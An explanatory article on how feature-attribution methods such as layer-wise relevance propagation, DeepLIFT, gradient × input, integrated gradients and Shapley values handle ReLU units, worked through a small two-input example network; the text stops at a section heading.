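# How attributions are propagated through ReLU units

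## What does it mean to divide a network's output among its inputs?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving a number to each component of the input, such as a pixel in an image or a value in a row of measurements. The number is positive if the component raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it. Researchers usually show the numbers for an image as a heatmap over its pixels. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a typical use, in which a network predicts a medical condition from a scan. A doctor who can see which part of the scan produced the prediction can more easily notice the model's weaknesses and allow for them. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) treats attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms, though in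 some methods one of these words refers to a specific quantity.

Neural networks compute their outputs in layers, and many attribution methods work backward through those layers. They split the output among the units just below it, then split each share again, until they reach the inputs. Two of the best known are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues' *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), and DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje's *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). Much of the difference between these methods comes from how they handle the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

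### The parts of a network

A neural network is made of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and adds a bias to get its pre-activation, z. A ReLU unit then outputs max(0, z), so it is active when z is positive and silent otherwise. Units that work in parallel form a layer, and the layers between the network's inputs and its output are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights and biases, and attribution does not change them. Computing the output from the inputs is called the forward pass.

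A very small network is enough to show how the methods differ:

y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden ReLU units. The first unit has weights 2 and −1 and no bias; the second has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. The output y is the first unit's value minus the second's. At x = (2, 1), the pre-activations are 4 − 1 = 3 and 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and y = 3 − 2 = 1. The problem is how to divide that 1 between x₁ and x₂.

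An obvious tool is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes when one input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. The chain rule gives each input's rate by multiplying the weights and slopes along each path from that input to the output, then adding the products. A ReLU has slope 1 where its pre-activation is positive and slope 0 where it is negative. At exactly zero the slope is undefined, and software usually uses 0. At (2, 1) both slopes are 1. The two paths from x₁ give 2 and −1, so its rate is 1. The two paths from x₂ give −1 and −1, so its rate is −2. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that one version of LRP and one of DeepLIFT amount to the same sum over paths, with another number allowed in place of the slope.

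The gradient alone is a poor measure of what an input contributed, because it describes only how the output responds to small changes in that input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, and the whole rise must be due to x because it is the only input. But the function is flat from x = 1 onward, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

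### The linear case, and what a ReLU does to it

The problem nearly disappears without ReLUs. In a linear model, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, each input adds its weight times its value to the output, regardless of the other inputs. Ancona and colleagues describe a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient, 1.05 and 10, shows where the next dollar would earn most, but not where the capital came from. With $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, the total is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second (misprinted as $1,000 in the paper). The first investment therefore contributes more, although the second has the larger gradient. All five methods that Ancona and colleagues compare return weight times value here.

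A bias causes a small difficulty even in a linear model, because it belongs to no input. In their linear example, Bach and colleagues divide it equally among the inputs. If the aim is to explain the difference between two outputs, the bias cancels because both outputs contain it.

Consider a ReLU applied to a linear function, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If x₂ is 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 2. If x₂ is 1, the same change adds only 1, because the first half of it brings the pre-activation from −1 to 0. If x₂ is 3, it adds nothing. The amount x₁ adds therefore depends on x₂. This means that the output at (2, 1), which is 1, can be divided in more than one way. Starting with both inputs at 0, raising x₁ first adds 2, and raising x₂ then subtracts 1. If x₂ is raised first, the output stays at 0, and raising x₁ then adds 1. The first order assigns 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, while the second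 assigns 1 and 0. Both divisions add up to the output, and both correctly describe what the function does in that order. Without the ReLU, both orders would assign 2 and −1.

This dependence is the reason for having hidden layers. D2L's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a bright pixel in a picture of clothing, which might belong to a sleeve, a handbag strap or a collar. Only the neighbouring pixels determine which, and a linear layer cannot represent that. The output of a network that can use context therefore does not divide cleanly into one part per input.

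### Explaining an output or explaining a change

Both accounts above rely on the unstated assumption that the inputs started at zero. This starting point is called a reference, or baseline, and it stands for the absence of whatever the explanation is about. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the use of a baseline by analogy with blame, since we judge whether something is a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For object recognition, they use a black image. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. They used all zeros for handwritten digits, whose background is black, but for DNA sequences they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

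LRP divides the output f(x), while DeepLIFT divides f(x) − f(x′), the change in output between the reference x′ and the actual input x. The two totals are equal when the output at the reference is zero, as it is for the running network with reference (0, 0), where the pre-activations are 0 and −1 and y = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a reference with an output near zero, partly because one can then read the attributions as shares of the output.

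The choice of reference can change the attributions even when the total is the same. The example network outputs 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the change to explain is 1 from either reference. At (1, 1), both hidden values are 1. From this reference, x₁ receives the whole amount, because x₂ is 1 at both the reference and the input. From (0, 0), x₂ receives a negative share, as the next calculation shows. Neither attribution is a mistake, because they explain changes from different references.

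### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is present. Members join one at a time, and each member's share is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every possible order. In attribution, the members are the inputs, and an input joins when it switches from its reference value to its actual value.

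Two inputs have two possible orders, and the example network needs only four evaluations. Its output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (2, 1), as before. The hidden values at (2, 0) are 4 and 1, so y = 3. The pre-activations at (0, 1) are −1 and 0, so y = 0.

| Order of arrival | x₁ adds | x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 3 − 0 = 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | −1 |

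The Shapley values are 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, and they add up to 1. For n inputs the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i in a random order. With n = 2 it is always 1/2.

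The number of sets in the formula doubles with every input, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs. Even a small image has thousands. A backward method needs only a pass or two through the network, and Shrikumar and colleagues present DeepLIFT as, among other things, a fast approximation to the Shapley value.

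A good argument for using the Shapley value as a yardstick is that Shapley proved it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total; interchangeable members get equal shares; a member who never makes a difference gets nothing; and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives a similar uniqueness result for attribution. But the theorem applies only once someone has defined what it means for an input to be absent, and it covers only rules based on switching each input fully on or fully off.

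Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, falls outside that class. It moves all the inputs together along a straight line from the reference to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each input's average gradient by that input's change. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), only the running network's first hidden unit is active for the first third of the distance, and the gradient is (2, −1). After that both units are active, and the gradient is (1, −2). The average is (4/3, −5/3), so the attributions are 8/3 and −5/3. These also sum to 1, but they differ from 2 and −1 even though the network, input and reference are the same. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a sharper case, the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients credits everything to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each input a half, and they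 call preferring one to the other "somewhat subjective". That seems right, and it means that comparing a method's attributions with (2, −1) measures how far the method departs from one well-understood convention, which doesn't prove the method wrong.

### Completeness, conservation, additivity and faithfulness

An attribution method has completeness if its attributions sum to the quantity being explained, either f(x) or f(x) − f(x′). This property is called "summation-to-delta" in the DeepLIFT literature, "efficiency" in game theory and "local accuracy" in Lundberg and Lee. It gives attributions the same unit as the output, so an attribution of 2 means two points of output. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most where people use the score itself, as in setting an insurance premium, and less where they only want the top label.

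*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that requiring completeness without a reference leads to a contradiction. For example, if a network always outputs 5, none of its inputs matters and each should receive zero, but completeness requires the attributions to add up to 5.

Completeness alone barely constrains how the output is divided. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier and a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For x₁ − x₂ at (2, 1), the rule assigns 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. The shares sum to the output of 1, as completeness requires, but x₂ appears to have raised the output when it actually lowered it.

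Conservation is a property of each propagation step, in which a unit must pass down exactly as much relevance as it received. Bach and colleagues build LRP on this requirement and write it as a chain of equal sums, one for each layer. If every step conserves relevance, the inputs' shares add up to the whole output, so conservation throughout the network implies completeness. Completeness doesn't imply conservation, since the Shapley calculation above was complete without assigning anything to a hidden unit.

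Additivity across outputs means that the attributions for the sum of two functions should equal the sum of their attributions. Many papers call this linearity and also require it for weighted sums. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the practical case of several models voting in an ensemble, where one would like to compute the ensemble's attributions as a weighted sum of its members' attributions. The Shapley value has this property, as the running network illustrates. With reference (0, 0), the Shapley values are 3.5 and −0.5 for the first hidden unit's output of 3, and 1.5 and 0.5 for the other unit's output of 2. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives 2 and −1 again.

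A method can easily have one of these properties without the other. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, but at (2, 1) the running network's gradient adds up to −1, not 1. The absolute-size rule's shares do add up to the output, but its shares for two functions may not add up to its shares for their sum. At (2, 1) it divides x₁ − x₂ into 2/3 and 1/3, and the function x₂ into 0 and 1, which add up to 2/3 and 4/3. The sum of the two functions is x₁, which the rule divides into 2 and 0.

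The literature uses the word "additive" for both ideas. Lundberg and Lee define an additive feature attribution method as one whose explanation is a constant plus one term for each input that is present. This definition describes the form of the explanation and leads towards completeness. Shapley's additivity condition concerns sums of functions. Sarpong and Commey's survey uses the first sense in its title and the second in its list of axioms. The distinction matters in Taimeskhanov and Garreau's work, which rejects completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity as the foundation of its framework.

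Attributions are faithful to the extent that they predict how the output changes when someone removes or alters some of the inputs. Ancona and colleagues turned this into a graded test, Sensitivity-n. A method passes for a given n if setting any n inputs to zero lowers the output by the sum of their attributions. When n is the total number of inputs, this is the same as completeness with a zero reference. They proved that none of the methods they compared can pass for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

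In the running network, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, a drop of 1. Setting x₂ to zero raises it from 1 to 3, a drop of −2. Attributions that predict the effect of each removal must therefore be 1 and −2 (the same as the gradient here, by coincidence). These sum to −1, but completeness requires a sum of 1. No pair of attributions can meet both requirements, because the two inputs interact and there is no third number to record the interaction.

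In practice, researchers measure how close a method comes to passing. For each n, Ancona and colleagues drew a hundred random sets of n inputs and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the actual changes in output, averaged over a thousand samples from each dataset. On a very shallow network for classifying film reviews, every method's correlation was close to 1 at almost every n, which suggests that the network treated each word more or less independently.

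Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that in tests of this kind, an image with pixels knocked out may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. They could find no empirical test that could tell apart the effects of damaging the data, the faults of the model and the faults of the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

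## What does layer-wise relevance propagation do at a ReLU?

LRP passes relevance unchanged from a ReLU's output to its pre-activation. It then splits the relevance among the terms of the weighted sum in the linear step just below. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, LRP's basic splitting rule produces exactly gradient × input, which is each input multiplied by the derivative of the network's output with respect to it. This is a little surprising, because Bach and colleagues designed LRP to work without derivatives and presented that as an advantage.

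### How a unit shares out its relevance

LRP starts by setting the output's relevance equal to the output's value. For a classifier, this is usually one class's score before the softmax, the final function that turns scores into probabilities. The class doesn't have to be the one the network predicted, according to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a description by Fraunhofer HHI, one of the institutes that developed the method.

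Relevance then moves down the network in messages. Each unit sends a message, which is just a number, to every unit that feeds into it. Conservation requires the messages that a unit sends to add up to its relevance, and Bach and colleagues add the constraint that its relevance must be the sum of the messages it receives. They define LRP by these constraints rather than by a formula, so many different rules count as LRP. To choose among them, they look at what each unit contributed in the forward pass. If xᵢ is the value of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j, the forward pass computes

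zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

xⱼ = max(0, zⱼ)

where bⱼ is the bias. The basic rule splits the relevance Rⱼ in the same proportions as the terms of the sum:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

The relevance of unit i is then the sum of these messages over all the units j that it feeds. Samek, Arras and colleagues call this rule LRP-0 in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They treat the bias as an extra input with a fixed value of 1 and a weight of bⱼ, so it receives a share of the relevance like any other input.

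If a term has the opposite sign to the total zⱼ, its message has the opposite sign to Rⱼ. Inputs that lowered the unit's activation therefore get relevance of the opposite sign to those that raised it.

The ReLU doesn't appear in the formula for the message. Bach and colleagues justify leaving it out by noting that the ReLU never decreases and maps zero to zero, so the terms of the sum are still a sensible measure of what each input contributed to the unit's output. They also point out that once Rⱼ is known, the split is the same for any activation function. The activation function does affect how much relevance the unit receives from the layer above, because it determines the unit's value xⱼ, on which that amount depends.

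### The running network

The table follows the relevance down from the output at (2, 1), where the hidden units have the values 3 and 2.

| Unit | Its relevance | Terms of its sum | Messages it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 3 from the first hidden unit, −2 from the second | 3 and −2 |
| First hidden unit | 3 | 4 from x₁, −1 from x₂ | 4 and −1 |
| Second hidden unit | −2 | 2 from x₁, 1 from x₂, −1 from the bias | −2, −1 and +1 |

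Adding up the messages gives relevances of 4 − 2 = 2 for x₁, −1 − 1 = −2 for x₂, and +1 for the bias. These sum to the output, 1, but the relevances of the two inputs alone sum to 0. The Shapley values were 2 and −1, so the methods agree on x₁ and differ on x₂ by the amount that LRP assigns to the bias.

A quicker calculation gives the same three numbers. Both ReLUs are active at (2, 1), so near that point the network computes (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1), or x₁ − 2x₂ + 1. At (2, 1) the terms of this formula are 2, −2 and 1. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the general case. For any particular input, a network of ReLUs acts as a linear function, and LRP-0 (which the paper calls the z-rule) splits the output into that function's terms.

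### An inactive ReLU

At (1, 3), the first hidden unit has a pre-activation of 2 − 3 = −1, so it outputs 0. The second has a pre-activation of 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, and the network's output is −3. The first unit contributes nothing to that output, so it receives no relevance and passes none back. The second unit receives all of the −3 and passes −1 to x₁, −3 to x₂ and +1 to its bias.

An inactive ReLU passes no relevance back, and LRP needs no special rule for this. The unit's value is zero, so every term it supplies to the layer above is zero, and the proportional split gives it no relevance. Its own terms, 2 from x₁ and −3 from x₂, have no effect on the result.

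### The ε-rule

Dividing by zⱼ causes trouble when zⱼ is close to zero, because the ratio zᵢⱼ/zⱼ can then be enormous. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small positive constant, ε, to push the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) × Rⱼ if zⱼ ≥ 0

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ − ε) × Rⱼ if zⱼ < 0

This is the ε-rule, or LRP-ε. Compared with LRP-0, it multiplies every message from a unit by |zⱼ| / (|zⱼ| + ε). With ε = 0.1, the example network's attributions at (2, 1) change from 2, −2 and 1 to about 1.79, −1.75 and 0.87. Some relevance disappears at each step, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.

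Units with smaller positive pre-activations lose a larger share of their relevance. When ε is 0.1, a unit with a pre-activation of 10 keeps 99% of its relevance, while one with a pre-activation of 0.1 keeps half. Samek and colleagues consider this useful because it pushes the relevance of units with weak or conflicting inputs towards zero, which makes the heatmap sparser. They also show that the ε-rule is equivalent to moving the reference point for a unit's inputs from zero, as in LRP-0, to a small fraction of their actual values. For an active unit, that fraction is ε / (xⱼ + ε), which leaves xⱼ / (xⱼ + ε) of each contribution, the same factor as above.

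### Why the result is gradient × input

The proof is easiest if we write each unit's relevance as its value times another number, which we can call its backward factor:

Rⱼ = xⱼcⱼ

The relevance of the output is its own value, so its backward factor is 1. Now suppose that we know the factors for one layer and want those for the layer below. LRP-0 says that

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Replace Rⱼ with xⱼcⱼ, and write xⱼ as f(zⱼ), where f is the activation function:

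Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ × [f(zⱼ) / zⱼ] × cⱼ

Every term contains xᵢ, so it comes out of the sum. What is left must be the backward factor of unit i:

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × [f(zⱼ) / zⱼ] × cⱼ

Compare this with the chain rule for the gradient of the output y:

∂y/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × f′(zⱼ) × ∂y/∂xⱼ

Both calculations start from 1 at the output and use the same weights. The only difference is that LRP uses f(z)/z where the gradient uses the slope f′(z). When a ReLU's pre-activation is positive, f(z)/z is z/z = 1, and the slope is also 1. When it is negative, f(z)/z is 0/z = 0, and the slope is also 0. The two calculations therefore agree at every layer, so at the inputs cᵢ is the gradient and Rᵢ is the input times the gradient.

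(At exactly zero f(z)/z is undefined, like the slope, and the same convention of 0 settles it.)

For the running example network at input (2, 1), the hidden units have backward factors of 1 and −1, so the inputs' factors equal the gradients from the first section, 1 and −2. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 2 and −2 again.

LRP passes relevance through a ReLU unchanged, even though the backward factor is multiplied by f(z)/z there. These are consistent because relevance is the backward factor times the unit's value, which is f(z) after the ReLU and z before it.

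Three groups published versions of this proof. In *Not Just A Black Box*, an early version of the DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) chained two linear steps and observed that the value of the unit between them cancels, because the upper step multiplies by it and the lower step divides by it. Only the value at the top remains in a denominator, and it cancels against the starting relevance. They then checked the ReLU case by case, much as above. Their result requires the output's relevance to equal its activation and ε to go to zero. If the network ends in a sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, they recommend starting from the value that enters the sigmoid.

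Kindermans and colleagues worked by induction from the top layer down, treated biases as inputs fixed at 1, and included max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values. The result holds for max-pooling because all the relevance goes to the largest value, which is also the only one with a nonzero gradient. Ancona and colleagues proved the more general statement, with f(z)/z for any activation function, and derived the ReLU result as a special case, crediting the two 2016 papers for it. For functions other than the ReLU, f(z)/z and the slope usually differ, so the two methods usually differ too.

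All three proofs concern LRP-0, or the ε-rule with a negligible ε. They do not cover the LRP rules that favour positive contributions (αβ, z⁺ and γ), which give different results even on ReLU networks. Running the ε-rule and gradient × input on the same ReLU network is in effect running one method twice, so agreement between their heatmaps is no extra evidence that either is right.

### The same result by rewriting the rules

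Hobson (2022), in *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reaches the equivalence slightly differently. Hobson lists the backward rule that each method uses for each type of layer, then asks how LRP's rules would look if one tracked relevance divided by activation instead of relevance itself.

| Layer | LRP's rule for relevance | The rule for relevance ÷ activation |
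|---|---|---|
| Maximum | All to the largest input | All to the largest input |
| Linear step | Split in proportion to xᵢwᵢⱼ | Multiply by the weight |
| Nonlinearity | Pass on unchanged | Multiply by f(z)/z |

With ReLUs, the right-hand column matches the ordinary gradient calculation at both the linear step and the nonlinearity. With other activation functions, it can differ at the nonlinearity. The rule for the linear step no longer contains a division. The pass starts with 1 at the output and ends with a multiplication by the input.

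Hobson also explains that LRP's numerical trouble comes from the bias, which some descriptions of LRP leave out of the denominator. Consider a unit with the terms 1 and −0.99 and a bias of 5. Its output is 5.01, nearly all of which comes from the bias. If its relevance is also 5.01 and the denominator contains only the two input terms, the inputs receive about 501 and −496, even though together they add only 0.01 to the output. With the bias in the denominator, the inputs receive 1 and −0.99, and the bias receives 5. Hobson's remedy is to feed the network an extra list of 1s, one for each bias, and assign them relevance like any other input.

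The equivalence with gradient × input depends on including the bias. In the running network, leaving it out would change the second hidden unit's messages to x₁ and x₂ from −2 and −1 to −4/3 and −2/3, and the totals would no longer match gradient × input.

### Computing it without division

With the bias included, a ReLU network doesn't really have the problem that ε is meant to solve, because the relevance shrinks along with the denominator. In the running network at (0.501, 1), the first hidden unit's terms are 1.002 and −1, so its pre-activation is only 0.002 and the ratios are 501 and −500. But the unit's relevance is also 0.002, so the messages are 1.002 and −1. Setting ε to 0.01 would cut both messages to a sixth of their size, although neither was too large.

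Computing the division directly can still cause problems, since a computer can't divide by zero and dividing by tiny numbers magnifies rounding errors. Gradient × input avoids this because the denominator has already cancelled algebraically. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) make this point in favour of the gradient form in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. It has no fraction, so it needs no ε, whose value is somewhat arbitrary and which distorts the result most where the denominator is smallest.

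LRP-0 is also much easier to program as gradient times input. Libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch compute gradients automatically by storing a derivative rule for each operation and chaining the rules. For a plain ReLU network, the programmer only has to get the gradient of the chosen output from the library and multiply it by the input.

For other activation functions, LRP replaces the slope in the usual gradient calculation with f(z)/z, the function's output divided by its input. Multiplying the resulting gradient by the network's input gives the LRP attributions. Ancona and colleagues implement this in a few lines of TensorFlow by registering a replacement derivative rule for the activation function. The rule multiplies the signal from the layer above by f(z)/z, with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. For a ReLU, f(z)/z is the same 1 or 0 as the slope,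 apart from the effect of the small constant, so the replacement is unnecessary.

Arras and colleagues get the same effect in PyTorch by changing the forward pass. They rewrite the activation g(z) as z × [g(z)/z] and tell the library to treat the bracket as a constant. The layer's output stays the same, but its derivative is now g(z)/z. They used this approach for AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. They timed it against an existing toolbox that computes relevance explicitly at every layer. Over 1,000 sentences, the median speed-up was 1.83 to 1.98 times on the language model BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times on Llama-3.2-1B. Transformers contain other operations that need similar changes, so unmodified gradient × input is not equivalent to LRP in these models.

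### What LRP inherits from the gradient

Because of this equivalence, LRP-0 has the same weaknesses as gradient × input on ReLU networks. One is that multiplying by the input always gives zero relevance to an input of zero, however the network uses it.

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits, and added increasing amounts of random noise to the images. Without noise the LRP-0 heatmaps were crisp, partly because the background pixels were zero. As the noise increased the heatmaps got worse, while maps of the gradient alone stayed fairly stable. The gradient map for a 4 also highlighted the gap at the top between its two vertical strokes, which makes sense because filling that gap would turn the 4 into a 9. On a clean image those pixels are black, so LRP-0 can't assign them any relevance. A crisp outline of the digit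 may therefore reflect the image more than the network. Kindermans and colleagues compared the maps by eye and called the evaluation preliminary, but the zero relevance of black pixels follows from the LRP-0 formula.

Another problem is that the gradient in deep ReLU networks can change erratically between very similar inputs, an effect known as shattered gradients. Samek and colleagues say this makes LRP-0 noisy, and they would reserve it for simple functions, such as the top few layers of an image classifier. They use the ε-rule in the upper layers more generally, and rules that favour positive contributions in the convolutional layers below, which scan the image for local patterns.

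A ReLU that outputs 0 has no relevance to pass on, so LRP misses the effect of an input that switches the unit off. At (1, 3) in the running network, x₂ switches off the first hidden unit. If x₂ were 0, that unit would output 2, the second would output 0, and y would be 2 instead of −3. So x₂ lowers the output by 5, but LRP-0 assigns it only −3. The missing 2 is what the first unit would have output. Shrikumar and colleagues made this their main objection to gradient-based methods in 2016, arguing that a ReLU that does not fire can still carry information. DeepLIFT recovers that information by comparing the unit's value with its value at a reference input.

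## How does DeepLIFT treat a ReLU, and when does it differ from LRP?

DeepLIFT runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, and explains the difference between the two outputs. In the backward pass, it multiplies the signal at each ReLU by the change in the unit's output between the two runs divided by the change in its pre-activation. LRP-0 in effect multiplies by 1 if the ReLU is active and by 0 if it is inactive. DeepLIFT's factor can be anything from 0 to 1, and it can differ from LRP-0's only if the unit is active in one run and inactive in the other.

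### Multipliers and their rules

Let x⁰ be a unit's value in the reference run, and let Δx = x − x⁰ be its change from there. DeepLIFT gives each unit a contribution to the change Δt in some target unit t. It requires the contributions of all the units in a layer to add up to Δt (completeness relative to the reference). A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change that made it:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

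This is much like a derivative, except that the change has a real size instead of being infinitely small. Multipliers also combine like derivatives. If the inputs xᵢ feed the hidden units hⱼ, and these feed t, then

m(xᵢ→t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→hⱼ) × m(hⱼ→t)

Shrikumar and colleagues call this the chain rule for multipliers. With it, one backward pass is enough for all the inputs. The contributions also sum to Δt at every layer, because the inputs' contributions to each hidden unit add up to Δhⱼ, and multiplying each Δhⱼ by m(hⱼ→t) and adding over the hidden units gives Δt.

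Two rules supply the individual multipliers. The Linear rule covers weighted sums, where the multiplier is just the weight. The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels and receives nothing. The Rescale rule covers any function of a single number, including the ReLU. Such a function has only one input, which must account for the whole change in output, so the multiplier is

[f(z) − f(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰)

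For a ReLU there are four cases.

| Reference run | Actual run | Rescale factor | LRP-0 factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 1 | 1 |
| Silent | Silent | 0 | 0 |
| Silent | Active | z / (z − z⁰) | 1 |
| Active | Silent | z⁰ / (z⁰ − z) | 0 |

In the last two rows, the factor is the fraction of the distance from z⁰ to z that lies above zero. A pre-activation that rises from −1 to 2 covers a distance of 3, of which 2 is above zero, so the factor is 2/3.

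If z and z⁰ are almost equal, dividing by their difference becomes unstable. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend using the gradient instead, since the ratio approaches it as the difference shrinks. The genomics library tangermeme does this when the difference is below one millionth, according to the code in its *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*.

### The running network

If the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (2, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1, so the change to explain is 1.

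| Hidden unit | Pre-activation | Output | Rescale factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Second | −1 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 2/3 |

The multiplier for x₁ is 2 × 1 along the path through the first unit and −1 × 2/3 along the other, or 4/3 in total. For x₂ it is −1 − 2/3 = −5/3. Multiplying by the changes in the inputs, 2 and 1, gives contributions of 8/3 and −5/3, which add up to 1.

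LRP-0 assigned 2 and −2 to the inputs and +1 to the bias. The two methods treat the first hidden unit identically. They differ only on the second, where DeepLIFT divides the unit's −2 between the inputs alone, as −4/3 and −2/3. Neither method reproduces the Shapley values of 2 and −1.

### Saturation, thresholds and silent units

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT for situations in which the gradient at the input misses what happened on the way there. One is saturation, where the output has already reached its limit, as in the one-input function in the first section. Their example has two inputs and amounts to

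y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At (1, 1) the gradient is zero, so gradient × input assigns zero to both inputs. Removing one input at a time also assigns them zero, because setting either to zero leaves the output at 1. But together the inputs raise the output by 1 relative to (0, 0). The ReLU's pre-activation falls from 1 to −1 while its output falls from 1 to 0, so the Rescale factor is 1/2. Each input's contribution is (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) × 1 = 1/2. The Shapley values are also 1/2 each.

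The same problem can occur at the output of a classifier. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, with both inputs at 0 in the reference run. The sigmoid starts at 0.5 and can rise by at most 0.5. If x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, x₁ gets the whole 0.5, but if both are 100, each gets only 0.25. The attribution to x₁ halves even though x₁ adds just as much to the sum. This is another reason Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain the value that enters the final sigmoid or softmax. For a softmax, they also subtract each input's average contribution over the classes.

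Thresholds cause a different problem. Consider max(0, x − 10) with a reference of 0.

| x | Output | Gradient × input: x, bias | DeepLIFT: x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1, −10 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 5 | 15, −10 | 5 |

Gradient × input jumps from 0 to about 10 as x passes the threshold, although the output barely changes. The bias receives an almost equal negative amount, but a heatmap of the inputs doesn't show it. At x = 10.1, the Rescale factor is 0.1/10.1, and multiplying it by the input's change of 10.1 gives an attribution of 0.1. DeepLIFT's attribution therefore grows continuously with the output.

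Shrikumar and colleagues found this effect in a network trained on simulated DNA. They inserted motifs, short patterns to which particular proteins bind, into random sequences 200 letters long, then compared the importance of each match with how closely it fitted the motif. The gradient × input scores rose abruptly at a certain quality of match and varied little among better matches, so weak matches could look very important. DeepLIFT's scores rose more gradually. On handwritten digits, though, integrated gradients, which also avoids the problems caused by saturation and thresholds, did about as well as gradient × input at choosing which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. Shrikumar and colleagues concluded that these problems probably weren't common in that network.

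The remaining case is a unit that is inactive now but was active at the reference. In the 2016 version of the paper, Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when both inputs go from 0 to −1, because a ReLU's output drops from 2 to 0. A formula that fits their numbers is 0.1 + 0.2 × ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2). The pre-activation falls by 3 and the ReLU's output by 2, so the Rescale factor is 2/3. DeepLIFT assigns a third of the −0.4 change to x₁ and two thirds to x₂. LRP passes nothing through the inactive unit, so the inputs get zero and the final bias gets the remaining output of 0.1.

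But DeepLIFT can only find such an effect if the unit is on at the reference. At (1, 3), x₂ turns off the running example's first hidden unit, which lowers the output by 2, and LRP-0 missed this reduction. With reference (0, 0), DeepLIFT misses it too, because the unit's pre-activation is 0 there and its output doesn't change. The contributions of x₁ and x₂ are −3/4 and −9/4, and both pass entirely through the second unit. With reference (1, 0), the first unit's output falls from 2 to 0, and DeepLIFT assigns x₂ the full output change of −5.

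### When LRP and DeepLIFT agree

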